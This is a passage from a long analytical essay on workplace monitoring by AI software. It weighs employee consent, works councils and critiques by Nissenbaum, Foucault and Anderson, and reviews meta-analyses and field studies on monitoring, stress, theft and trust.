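The study is small, its participants came from the researchers' own networks and mailing lists, and they were reacting to an imaginary app, so it can't show how common the pressure is. But many participants felt they might have to agree to Amellio even though it was optional. A compulsory policy would presumably put people under more pressure.

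"Duress" is probably too strong a word for some cases. A robber threatens to take what the victim already has, whereas an insurer that offers an applicant a monitored job gives her an option she didn't have before. Philosophers disagree about whether an offer can be coercive. Willborn cites Heidi Hurd, who thinks it can't because it only adds choices, and Joel Feinberg, who thinks it can if the person making the offer created the bad situation. But Ines's employer changed the terms after six years and would take away a job she already had, which is a threat in the ordinary sense. An applicant who reads a clear policy before accepting the job has a much better claim to have agreed.

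Defenders of the individual version have two main replies.

Defenders first reply that people accept nearly every term of a job while depending on their employer. Employees rarely negotiate their hours, health plan or dress code, and Willborn notes that consent is everywhere in employment law. If dependence invalidated agreement to monitoring, it would invalidate these agreements too. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that employees can never consent. But the comparison with other job terms also counts against the defenders. Employees can't sign away the minimum wage, because agreement alone isn't considered enough to protect them, so their agreement on pay counts only above that minimum.

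Willborn answers that a minimum wage protects fair pay as well as choice, while privacy protects only choice. But monitoring seems to involve more than the employee's choice. A colleague who sends Ines a message about his divorce has a stake in who reads it, and so do the clients in her screenshots. Software that reads messages always involves someone Ines can't consent for, and Willborn accepts that harm to third parties can override consent.

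The second reply is that competition for staff restrains employers. If monitoring is bad enough, people leave, and the employer has to pay more or monitor less. This depends on how much it costs to leave. Suppose Ines would give up 1,000 a year to be rid of the screenshots, expects to stay four more years, and would lose 6,000 by changing jobs. She stays, because avoiding the screenshots is worth only 4,000 to her. The company concludes that she has accepted them, though she objects strongly. It could make the monitoring up to 50% worse before she had a reason to leave. If changing jobs cost her only 500, she would leave, and the company might reconsider.

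Competition also can't discourage monitoring that employees don't know about or that every employer uses. Arnet mentions slow labour markets, places with few employers, and industries where monitoring has become standard. Electronic monitoring is so common in large US organisations that Ines might well find the same software at the next insurer.

The reply does hold for people whom several employers want. In 2005 the Chicago Bulls wanted the basketball player Eddy Curry to take a DNA test for a heart condition. According to Willborn, they offered to keep paying him $5 million a year if he passed and $400,000 a year for 50 years if he failed. Curry refused, and the Bulls traded him to the New York Knicks, who presumably didn't ask for a test. Arnet reports that Meta introduced limits such as 30-minute breaks from monitoring after staff objected to having their computer activity recorded to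 train AI. The breaks are a real concession, but they don't give staff a right to refuse the recording.

The philosopher Adam Moore offers a useful test for separating these cases. In *Employee Monitoring and Computer Technology* (2000), he allows that an employee may trade privacy for something like time off or training, but warns that the deal may have been made in unfair conditions. Monitoring passes his test of "hypothetical thick consent", roughly, if employees would still agree to it even if comparable jobs were easy to find. Ines and most of her colleagues would probably still agree to access logs, but it is doubtful that they would agree to screenshots of their screens at home.

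### Agreement through a union or works council

Perhaps a body that represents all the clerks can refuse where a single clerk can't, because the company can't replace its whole staff as easily as it can replace Ines. Representatives can also ask questions without revealing who has a medical condition or a grievance, and they can spend weeks on a contract that Ines read in two minutes. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that works with unions, argues in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that workers need this kind of countervailing power as employers deploy AI. Blanche also wants employees to help design monitoring, and thinks it isn't enough to announce a system and invite comments.

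How much power staff have depends on the country and the contract:

| Arrangement | What the employer must do | If staff object |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's tick-box | Tell her | She signs or loses her job |
| Most common US union clause on these tools | Notify workers | The clause alone does not stop the employer |
| France, companies with at least 50 employees | Inform and consult the works council before introducing the system | The employer must wait for the consultation to end, and may then go ahead |
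| Germany, workplaces with a works council | Reach an agreement with the council | A conciliation committee decides |

In France, as Canale and Soulis explain, the employer must inform and consult the works council (CSE) before it introduces any means of monitoring employees' activity. The employer must also tell each employee about the system in advance. The council gives an opinion, but the employer may proceed even if that opinion is negative.

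The right to be consulted still gives the works council some power over timing. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI applications until it had finished consulting its council. The company had started piloting them before the council gave its opinion. It called this a trial, but the court treated it as a first use of the tools. The case was about AI tools in general, but the same duty to consult first applies to monitoring.

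German councils have a stronger right. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives them co-determination, a right of joint decision, over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts read "designed to" as "suitable for", so an employer can't avoid the rule by saying it bought the software for another purpose. If the two sides can't agree, the matter goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the committee's decision replaces the agreement. The council can stop the employer from acting alone, but it doesn't have a permanent veto. Since 2021 the Act has also entitled councils to an outside expert when they have to assess AI.

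Ines's company has 900 employees, so in Germany it would have a council of 13, and two members could do council work full time. The council might accept access logs and automatic checks on large file transfers, but reject screenshots at home and any use of the data in performance reviews. It might also insist on seeing the written descriptions the model uses and approving changes to them. An agreement like this would be far better informed and more specific than Ines's tick. It would also be freer, because the council could say no without anyone losing a job.

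In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg, Germany, rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The employer couldn't see what employees typed, so the court found no monitoring over which the council had a right of co-determination. The council's case would have been much stronger if the employer had supplied company accounts whose logs it could read.

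### Limits of collective agreement

Collective agreement doesn't fully meet the conditions of consent either. Ines may have voted against the council members who accepted the logs, but the agreement still covers her. It resembles a law passed by an elected parliament more than a personal promise, and it is legitimate if the council had real power and fair elections. The ability to withdraw is also limited. A German council can end a works agreement with three months' notice, but in matters of co-determination the old terms stay in force until a new agreement or a committee decision replaces them.

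A council may also fail to protect employees because its members don't understand the software, are too close to management, or have to decide before the supplier has explained what the model does. A union may trade monitoring for higher pay, which suits most members but harms the few whom the system flags most often. A union also can't consent to every kind of monitoring on its members' behalf. Willborn cites a case against the trucking company Consolidated Freightways, which had hidden cameras behind mirrors in the toilets at one of its terminals. A US appeals court held in 2001 that the union contract could not be read as consent to the cameras.

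The biggest limit of collective agreement is that many people have no one to bargain for them. The French duty to consult starts at 50 employees. German employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but somebody has to organise the election, and many workplaces have no council. In the United States, about one employee in ten belongs to a union. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth survey, 38% of union members had a contract clause on these tools, which comes to roughly 4% of all US employees. Collective agreement is probably the best form of agreement available, but a defence that rests on it covers few American workplaces.

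### What workers ask for

Workers mostly tell pollsters that they want to know about monitoring. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, commissioned a poll with David Binder Research in May 2026. Its *New Polling* reports that 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588 people. The federation was testing support for its own AI programme, and almost anyone would agree to a right to know that has no downside for them, so the 94% figure is little evidence of how strongly people feel.

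In the same poll, 7% of those in work said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring them, and 70% said it had not. The federation presents this as a gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them. Some of the 70% presumably work for employers that have no AI monitoring to disclose, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, by an amount the poll didn't measure.

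Workers can be comfortable with monitoring and still want disclosure. Long Island Business News (2026) reported a survey of New York workers in which 84% wanted the law to require employers to disclose any use of AI in hiring, promotions or evaluations. In the survey, 54% were very or somewhat comfortable with software that tracks their activity to monitor productivity, and 46% were uncomfortable. Even if all the uncomfortable respondents wanted disclosure, at least 38% of all respondents wanted it and were comfortable with monitoring.

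These surveys record quick answers to questions that many people had probably never considered. By contrast, workers in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *What Do Workers Want?* (2025) met for three sessions, discussed proposals in small groups, questioned a balanced panel of experts, and gave their opinions again at the end. They strongly supported a right to more transparency, but they also backed limits on location tracking and a ban on surveillance outside working hours. Such a ban would protect Ines regardless of what she had signed.

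## The view that some monitoring is wrong even when it is disclosed

A ban on surveillance outside working hours that applies whatever employees have signed needs a reason why the monitoring itself is wrong. Philosophers have offered several, based on where information ends up, how constant watching affects people, what respect requires, and who can hold an employer to account. These arguments don't all rule out the same practices, and most allow some monitoring.

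### Information that leaves its setting

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that clearer notices can't repair a system that relies on notice and consent, because the system assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She calls the conflict between clarity and completeness the transparency paradox. She was writing about websites, but a clerk who receives a monitoring policy is in much the same position. A notice short enough for her to read leaves out how the software labels her messages, and a complete one would be too long for her to follow.

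In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she proposed instead that information should move in ways that suit the setting it came from. A doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), she describes any flow of information by the people involved, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves. In her example, a credit bureau sends a mortgage applicant's report to a bank on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Consent is one such condition, as are confidentiality and legal obligation. She therefore thinks that people who define privacy as control over one's own information mistake one part of it for the whole.

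Take the colleague who writes to Ines about his divorce, this time on the company's chat system:

| | Without monitoring | With AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Ines | Ines, a model and perhaps a security analyst |
| Type of information | News about a divorce | The news, plus a label such as "distressed" |
| Condition | In confidence | Automatically, under a staff policy |

Telling both of them about the software affects only the last row. The colleague's news can still reach a stranger, with a label he didn't write.

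Nissenbaum doesn't treat every new flow of information as wrong, since many have replaced worse arrangements. She would compare the new flow with the old one in three steps, illustrated here with the screenshots from Ines's home. First, she would weigh the interests of everyone affected, including shifts in power. The company may catch a leak, but Ines may end up showing it her bank balance. Second, she would consider general values such as fairness and autonomy. Third, she would ask whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. An insurer has to keep its clients' details private, but the screenshots copy those details into a second archive that someone could steal. They also do nothing for family life, one of the purposes of a home. An access log would show who opened which file without either problem, so the screenshots probably fail the test.

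On this view, stating a purpose doesn't make such monitoring acceptable. Many privacy codes let a company collect only what its stated purpose requires, but they also let the company choose that purpose. Nissenbaum compares this to a "blank check". Ines's policy, for example, allows monitoring for "other legitimate business purposes".

Monitoring messages raises a further difficulty, because one inbox serves many settings. Ines may write to a client, a friend and a union representative in the same hour. Nissenbaum thinks Google overlooked this when it built the social network Buzz on its email service, which provoked outrage. She admires the compromise in US telephone law, which lets a phone company listen to calls to provide the service or protect its property, but bars random monitoring except for quality checks. She warns that laxer rules could discourage intimate or political conversation.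 By analogy, an employer could scan messages for malware and block a file of client data from leaving, but could not have a model interpret everything its staff write.

According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum's theory may now be the dominant one among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, though US state privacy laws still mostly follow notice and choice. The theory's weak point is that someone has to decide what the norms of a setting are. Most US workers already report some electronic monitoring, so an employer could claim that the norm at work has changed. Nissenbaum can reply that even a common practice has to pass her test, but then the dispute becomes what work is for. An employer who thinks work is only about production will reach different answers from one who thinks people also make friends and earn self-respect there.

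### The watched person who disciplines himself

In *Panopticon*, a series of letters written in 1787, the English philosopher Bentham described a circular building with cells around the edge and an inspector hidden behind blinds in the centre. Bentham thought the inspector should ideally watch everyone all the time. Since that was impossible, he wanted each person to believe at every moment that the inspector might be watching. He recommended the design for factories, hospitals and schools as well as prisons. He also thought the inspector had to actually watch people often, because they try small offences first and soon learn whether inspection is loose or strict.

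Foucault (1977), in *Panopticism*, treated the panopticon prison as a model of how modern power works. The prisoner always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone is looking. He therefore disciplines himself and "becomes the principle of his own subjection". The effect is the same whoever is in the tower and whatever their motive.

This is a problem for the defence of monitoring as an open deterrent. In the deterrence model, monitoring can deter employees only if they know about it, so notice makes a panopticon effective. Defenders say notice protects employees, but Foucault would see it as the means of controlling them.

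The main objection to deterrence is that it controls everyone. Suppose 9 of the 900 people at Ines's company would sell a client list if they thought they could get away with it. The announcement may stop all nine. The other 891 gain nothing from selling the list, so the threat of a penalty can't change their decision. But 42,768 of the 43,200 screenshots the company saves each day are of their screens, and they can't be sure what else the software might flag. A clerk who would never steal may still stop reading job advertisements at lunch, or apologise in the chat for a slow morning.

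Foucault also undermines the promise that monitoring is "a deterrent, not a punishment". He thinks that power of this kind is strongest when it never has to intervene. If an employer has dismissed nobody, the reason may be that the system controls its staff thoroughly.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that honest people put up with precautions all the time. Passengers who would never hijack a plane still queue at airport security, and few of them think this wrongs them. This is a good answer when the check is narrow. An access log covers only what Ines does all day as part of her job, so she has little reason to think about it, but screenshots give her a reason to think about everything on her screen. The objection is therefore much stronger against broad monitoring than against narrow checks, and its strength depends partly on how much stress the monitoring causes.

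Bentham's inspector could watch only some of the people some of the time, but an AI model can process every screenshot. Ines can be fairly certain that the software is monitoring her, but she doesn't know what it flags or when an analyst will open her record. Her employer could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing the kinds of conduct that produce a flag and telling staff whenever an analyst has looked at their records. The company would then be less like a panopticon and could still deter theft.

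### Dignity, autonomy and inferred emotions

Foucault describes this kind of power more than he explains what is wrong with it. Leading people to follow rules when nobody is looking isn't enough to make it wrong, since parents hope their children will do the same with good rules. The objection needs an account of what the watched person loses. Bentham came close to giving one in his letter on schools, where he raised the worry that constant inspection would replace the spirit of a free citizen with a soldier's discipline and produce machines in human form. He answered that he wouldn't mind what anyone called the pupils, "so they were but happy ones".

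People who agree with Bentham can judge monitoring by its effects on happiness. Arnet sets out the opposing view, that respect for people makes it suspect to trade their dignity for productivity at all. He adds that even someone who only counts benefits should be cautious, because a more productive company may be making something harmful, such as tobacco. He demands a stronger justification for more intrusive monitoring, and he doesn't think productivity justifies the most invasive software. His argument works well against counting Ines's keystrokes but much less well against security monitoring, which protects clients whose dignity also matters.

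Notice helps least when software infers emotions, because disclosure replaces one harm with another. If the company keeps the software secret, it learns about moods that an employee chose not to share. If it tells her, she has to control her face and voice all day so that a model will read them correctly, and she loses some of the ordinary freedom to look bored in a meeting. The Conversation's *Workplace surveillance* reports that workers worry about having to perform the "right" expressions.

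Employees can also read an accurate notice and still learn very little. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) discusses a difficulty for her own theory, that norms about types of information do not seem to apply to raw data such as GPS coordinates because the data seems to have no meaning. Keystroke timings are similar. Ines could read a policy that lists "typing patterns" without learning that a model may use them to label her "anxious".

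Some employers already use such tools. In *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the director of a labour group calls the secret tracking of workers' emotional states one of the most frightening findings of *Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report. The report drew on the experience of 25 workers, enough to show that the practice exists but not how common it is. California had already passed a law against such tools when the report appeared.

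Scoring friendliness is a harder case. Customers are supposed to hear a server's greeting, and a manager standing nearby could always hear it too, so Burger King's headset breaks few norms about who may have that information. Checking whether someone greeted a customer is close to checking whether they wore the uniform. Scoring the warmth of a voice demands more of workers, because they must show signs of a feeling and are scored by a model on how well they do it. A shy worker with a flat voice may do everything the job requires and still score badly. The dignity argument therefore counts against scoring tone, but it gives little reason to forbid a reminder to say "welcome".

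### Power without accountability

The philosopher Anderson (2015) objects more to employers' power than to any particular software. In *Private Government*, the published version of her Princeton lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, she argues that most US workplaces are governments because managers give orders and punish people who disobey. She calls such a government private when it treats its decisions as none of its subjects' business. Employers' surveillance of email and phone calls is one of her examples.

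The republican idea of freedom explains why disclosure isn't enough. A person lacks republican freedom when someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if that power is never used to interfere with her. An employer may never misuse the screenshots it takes of an employee's work, but it could rewrite its policy next month without asking her. Notice makes her aware of this power but doesn't reduce it.

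Anderson writes that in the early twentieth century the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors unannounced into its workers' homes. Workers qualified for its $5 daily wage only if they kept the house clean, ate a healthy diet, didn't drink and took in no boarders. They presumably knew the conditions, and many needed the money, but few people today would think their knowing made the inspections acceptable. An employer that requires screenshots from a work laptop used at home also makes access to the home a condition of pay, although the software records much less than an inspector could see.

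Some economists deny that employers have this kind of authority. Anderson quotes Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who compared firing an employee to changing one's grocer. She replies that shopkeepers stay independent of their customers after a sale, whereas workers can't separate themselves from the labour they sell, so an employer who buys it gains command over them. She adds that quitting often costs US workers more than being fired, because workers who quit can't claim unemployment insurance. She also draws an analogy with the old law of marriage, under which a wife lost her right to own property. Letting women choose their husbands or divorce them freely would not have made that law just, because, as Anderson puts it, "Consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself."

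Anderson accepts that large-scale production needs managers with open-ended authority. She considers four ways to hold them accountable: the freedom to leave, rules that bind managers, basic rights, and a say for workers in how the workplace runs. Privacy during breaks could be one of the rights. She thinks nothing adequately replaces giving workers a say, because general rules can't fit every workplace and are rarely enforced for the worst-off workers.

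On Anderson's view, the wrong lies in who decides, so a works council with real power could in principle approve screenshots at home. Nissenbaum's view is more restrictive, because a council can't speak for the colleague with the divorce or the clients on Ines's screen. Anderson's solution also has a practical problem. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers*, from the National Employment Law Project, a US workers' rights group, lists the suppression of collective action among the problems that monitoring tools have made worse. If an employer can read the messages in which staff discuss forming a union, monitoring can weaken the body that was supposed to control it.

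### Employers' replies

Managers have always watched workers, but that history includes Ford's home inspections, so it can't justify much. Monitoring has also changed, because a human supervisor is visible, looks away and forgets. A supervisor who glances at Ines's screen four times a day might remember one of those moments, while the software keeps 48 images that can be searched years later. Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes automated cameras as "unblinking eyes" that see more than a person can. VentureBeat's *Work at home AI surveillance is a move in the wrong direction* cites a University of California, Berkeley report that called algorithmic control "granular, scalable, and relentless". The appeal to history does succeed where software does roughly what a supervisor did, such as checking a small sample of calls for quality.

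Even Bentham thought inspection was of little use when workers were paid by the piece, except for teaching them and preventing waste. He thought it was obviously useful when they were paid by the hour. Ines earns a salary, but her company can count the claims she settles and check a sample for mistakes. By Bentham's reasoning, it has little need to count her keystrokes.

Monitoring by software is less intrusive than monitoring by a supervisor only if it replaces human listening and the company deletes the scores it doesn't need. Suppose a supervisor listens to 10 of the 400 calls Ines takes each month. If a model instead scores all 400 and sends the supervisor the 10 worst, a human hears no more calls than before. The supervisor also no longer picks the calls, so a grudge can't affect which ones are checked. But the company now has a score for every call she took.

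The claim about bias has a long history. Bentham called inspection a "shield to innocence", because the chief inspector could also see how the guards treated the prisoners. He wanted to open the prison to the public, so that visitors could watch the inspector. An employer could copy this by letting staff or their representatives check how managers use the system, but usually managers monitor staff and not the reverse.

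SHRM's *The Ethics of Employee Surveillance*, from an association of human resources professionals, recommends monitoring every employee uniformly for fairness. Uniform monitoring stops a manager from picking on one person, but it doesn't make the standard fair. Ethisphere, a business ethics organisation, points out that deciding who counts as "productive" is never a neutral measurement. If a model marks down a regional accent, it does so on every call by every clerk who has one, while a biased supervisor affects one team. Víctor Sánchez, the director whom Lansing interviewed, says employers often treat imperfect tools "as gospel". He described workers who lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to speak to. An employee treated unfairly by a supervisor at least knows who is responsible.

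Some jobs justify close watching. Nissenbaum's test supports this because it considers the purposes of a setting. Casinos and cockpits can justify monitoring that would be excessive in a library, because casinos handle cash and pilots carry passengers. But a good reason to watch a task doesn't automatically justify watching the whole person. The insurer's duty to its clients gives it a reason to monitor what Ines does with their files, but not her mood or her kitchen.

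Open Forum's *Surveillance nation*, by ethicists at the University of Melbourne, suggests that employers ask whether they could reach the same goal without identifying or collecting data on individual workers. A camera that counts people in a building can enforce a limit on crowding without knowing who anyone is. Software that checks for hard hats on a building site could work similarly. A company investigating theft eventually needs a name, but it could hide names until an analyst had confirmed a suspicious transfer.

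### Ranking monitoring by intent and priority

*Do we need watchful eyes on our workers* (Sebastian, Ehinger and Miller, 2025) proposes a general ethical framework, based on the employer's intent and priorities, for limiting the use of computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. The paper notes that employers use the technology for productivity, safety and security. Ranking those aims improves on a policy that treats every "business purpose" as equal. If safety comes first, a camera that warns a worker about a moving forklift is much easier to justify than an identical camera that times toilet breaks.

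Intent is a less reliable guide when one system serves several aims. Nissan's cameras can serve efficiency as well as ergonomics, and a company that knows safety ranks highest has a reason to describe its cameras as safety equipment. A well-intentioned system can also be very intrusive. An employer might sincerely want to help depressed employees, but it would have to infer its employees' emotions to identify them.

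Ranking monitoring by intent therefore works best if the employer builds the intent into the equipment. A hard-hat camera that sends an alert and keeps no footage can't time anyone's breaks, even if the employer later wants it to. A camera that stores named video can be used for both alerts and timing breaks, so its ranking depends on what the employer says it is for.

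## Whether monitoring prevents misconduct, and what it costs in stress and trust

Supporters defend monitoring as a deterrent to misconduct, while critics often argue that it harms employees. Researchers have tested both claims since the 1980s. Psychologists, mostly using surveys and laboratory tasks, have found that monitoring is associated with slightly more stress and misconduct. Economists who tracked theft and false reports at companies have found that monitoring can reduce both. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two groups measured.

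### Two large meta-analyses

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It includes 63 studies, selected from 9,617 search results, that covered 70 separate groups of people. Some studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and others asked employees how much their employer monitored them. The outcomes included counterproductive work behaviour, voluntary acts that harm the employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage or deliberate slacking.

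Each result is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two things go together, with zero meaning no relationship. The last column shows how uncertain each average is.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
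| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Siegel and colleagues predicted that monitoring would be associated with better performance, but it wasn't. They made no prediction about misconduct because, in theory, fear of being caught should reduce it and resentment should increase it. On average, monitored employees misbehaved slightly more.

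The other, larger meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. In that version, monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress, 0.34 with the feeling that monitoring invades privacy, and 0.11 with task performance, a small gain that the published analysis did not support.

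The two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate sets of data would be. A later review, König's *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), also describes the overall effect on performance as neutral, with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. König co-wrote the smaller meta-analysis, so his review isn't an independent check either. He suggests that monitoring may have opposing effects that cancel out in the average.

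### What correlations this small mean

Monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the differences in how much people misbehave, because its correlation with misconduct is 0.09, and 0.09 squared is 0.0081. A correlation of that size would result if, for example, 545 of 1,000 monitored employees broke some rule in a year, compared with 455 of 1,000 unmonitored ones.

Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects still matter because employees live with monitoring for hours a day over many years. That is plausible for stress, but a correlation can't show that the harm accumulates. People might also get used to being monitored, which Ravid and colleagues list as an open question.

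The correlations also vary widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and misconduct averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. An employer can't tell from the average whether its own workplace is one of them.

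These correlations also don't show that monitoring causes misconduct. An insurer that has lost client files is more likely to install monitoring than one that hasn't, so the misconduct may come first. The type of job may also matter, because simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor and may bore and frustrate people whether or not anyone monitors them.

Researchers also relied on employees or their co-workers to report misconduct in all 11 samples. An employee who resents the company may notice its monitoring more and be more willing to admit to slacking. The measure also combines serious acts, such as theft, with trivial ones, such as browsing the web on company time. If monitoring reduced theft but increased idle browsing, the combined score might still go up.

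Experiments can show cause, because the researcher decides who is monitored, but the experiments in this field are often artificial. In one that Siegel and colleagues cite, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another, students folded paper aeroplanes. Nobody in these studies could lose a job. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in the laboratory samples and 0.16 in those from real workplaces.

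Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. But the workplace figure may be too high if employers tend to monitor the more stressful jobs. They also found that monitoring was associated with much more stress when the system gave employees feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02). However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may have little to do with feedback.

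### Where monitoring changed what people did

Field studies avoid some of these problems because they record conduct directly. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five US chains that adopted theft-detection software. In one well-known form of theft, the "wagon wheel", a server takes payment for a drink, moves the drink in the till system to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, reprints the first bill and pockets the difference. The software looked for six patterns of this kind and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved.

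The software company installed the system on its own team's schedule, which had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that already had the software with others still waiting for it. This is much better than comparing restaurants that chose monitoring with restaurants that didn't, though not as good as assigning restaurants at random.

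After installation, theft the software could identify fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%, and tips rose by 0.3 percentage points. The revenue gain is more than 100 times the fall in identified theft, too large for that fall alone to explain. The software's makers designed it to miss doubtful cases rather than accuse innocent servers, so it may have stopped far more theft than it identified. Servers who could no longer steal may also have worked harder for tips, and managers who spent less time looking for theft may have run the restaurant better.

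Managers reduced theft without dismissing many people. Most were reluctant to fire the servers named in the reports because they would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Instead, they usually told staff about the software, either in an announcement or in conversation. Among servers who worked in the same restaurant before and after the software was introduced, theft fell by about as much as it did overall, so the improvement came mainly from changed behaviour. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report named them, so they probably left by choice.

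Of the studies here, the restaurant study comes closest to bearing out the promise that monitoring is "a deterrent, not a punishment". Servers apparently believed that misconduct might have unpleasant consequences, although it seldom did. But the study followed most restaurants for only a few months after installation, and servers might eventually have stopped worrying if they saw colleagues keep their jobs after several reports.

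The company that sells the monitoring software supplied the data, and the restaurants began receiving weekly productivity rankings of their servers when monitoring began. To test whether the rankings explained the results, Pierce and colleagues looked at bartenders, who weren't ranked. Bartenders' sales rose in a similar way, and their theft appeared to fall, though that estimate was less certain. Nobody could check whether servers who stopped stealing cash began taking food and drink home, because the till system doesn't record that.

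*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a cleaner test, an experiment at a company whose call-centre staff telephoned people to ask for donations. Staff earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some, and the company checked for invented pledges. The researchers varied the rate of these checks. Many employees cheated more when the checks became less likely to expose them, as the deterrence model predicts. A substantial proportion didn't respond, and whether someone responded was related to how well they thought the company treated its staff.

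Pierce and colleagues acknowledge that this study has the advantage of being a true experiment. It also shows that deterrence mattered a great deal to some employees and hardly at all to others who did the same job, a difference that cannot be seen in the restaurant averages.

*The impact of management practices on employee productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020) tested monitoring, feedback, targets and donations to charity as ways to get 335 highly skilled workers, captains at the airline Virgin Atlantic, to save fuel. Monitoring and targets worked best, and the captains' job satisfaction also improved. The researchers could compare captains with and without targets. But every captain in the experiment knew that the airline was measuring fuel use, so the researchers had to judge the effect of monitoring mainly by comparing the captains' conduct before and after it began.

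Wasting fuel isn't misconduct, and captains give up very little by saving it, so the result is better evidence of how monitoring affects habits than of whether it prevents theft. It does show that monitoring need not lower job satisfaction, at least when skilled employees can see the point of what their employer measures.

### What happened when hospitals stopped monitoring

The study of hospital hand-washing has the longest record. Before monitoring, hospital staff washed their hands less than half the times they should have. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a system that recorded each caregiver's use of hand-washing dispensers. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 hospitals over more than three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

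Hand-washing compliance rose sharply when monitoring began and then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that by the third year, use of the dispensers was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. The researchers calculated that at this rate it would take ten years to fall to its level before the programme, and they warned that managers cannot simply "monitor and forget".

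Some hospital units later stopped monitoring individuals' hand hygiene but kept recording how often staff used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that compliance there fell below its level before monitoring. If monitoring had only added a fear of being noticed, removing it should have returned people to their old habits. The lower level suggests that monitoring had also weakened their own reasons for washing their hands, and that this effect outlasted the monitoring.

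The units that stopped monitoring weren't chosen at random, so another explanation is possible. They may have had less committed managers, or their staff may have taken the programme's removal as a sign that hand-washing no longer mattered. Even so, this is some of the best field evidence that monitoring can do lasting damage to good conduct, and it should worry employers who think they can try a system for a year and switch it off without consequences.

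### Studies of backfire

*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of whether monitoring makes employees more likely to break rules. In a survey of about 100 employees in the United States, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property, stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. The survey couldn't show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, so the researchers also gave about 200 employees a set of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more than the others.

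Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and rely more on the company to check what is right. Fair treatment weakened the effect. The experiment shows cause, but its participants had little to lose by cheating, so its setting resembles an office where staff know about monitoring and don't expect it to have consequences. Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis includes Thiel and colleagues' work, so the 0.09 already reflects it and it shouldn't count as evidence twice.

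*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a game that isolated people's resentment of being controlled. One player received 120 points and could give some of them to a second player, for whom each point was worth double. Before the first player decided, the second could either leave the choice open or impose a small minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish first player would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so the second player would always gain by imposing it.

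Most players gave less when a minimum was imposed than they would have given freely. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. When the minimum was small, the person who imposed it lost more points than they gained. When it was 20 points, the extra points forced from selfish players roughly made up for what the others held back.

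The experiment was a laboratory game that tested a minimum payment, not surveillance. The distrust was also personal, because one player had chosen to control another. Monitoring software that covers all 900 people in a company, including directors, may feel less like an accusation. But the players had no history together, while Ines has worked for her insurer for six years and has more goodwill to lose.

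### Adding loyalty to the model

The basic deterrence model leaves out the reasons that keep most people honest when no one could catch them. Pierce and colleagues allow for these in their account of restaurant theft, where a server may suffer moral costs from stealing even without any monitoring. Adding such a term for loyalty to the employer gives a new condition for breaking the rule:

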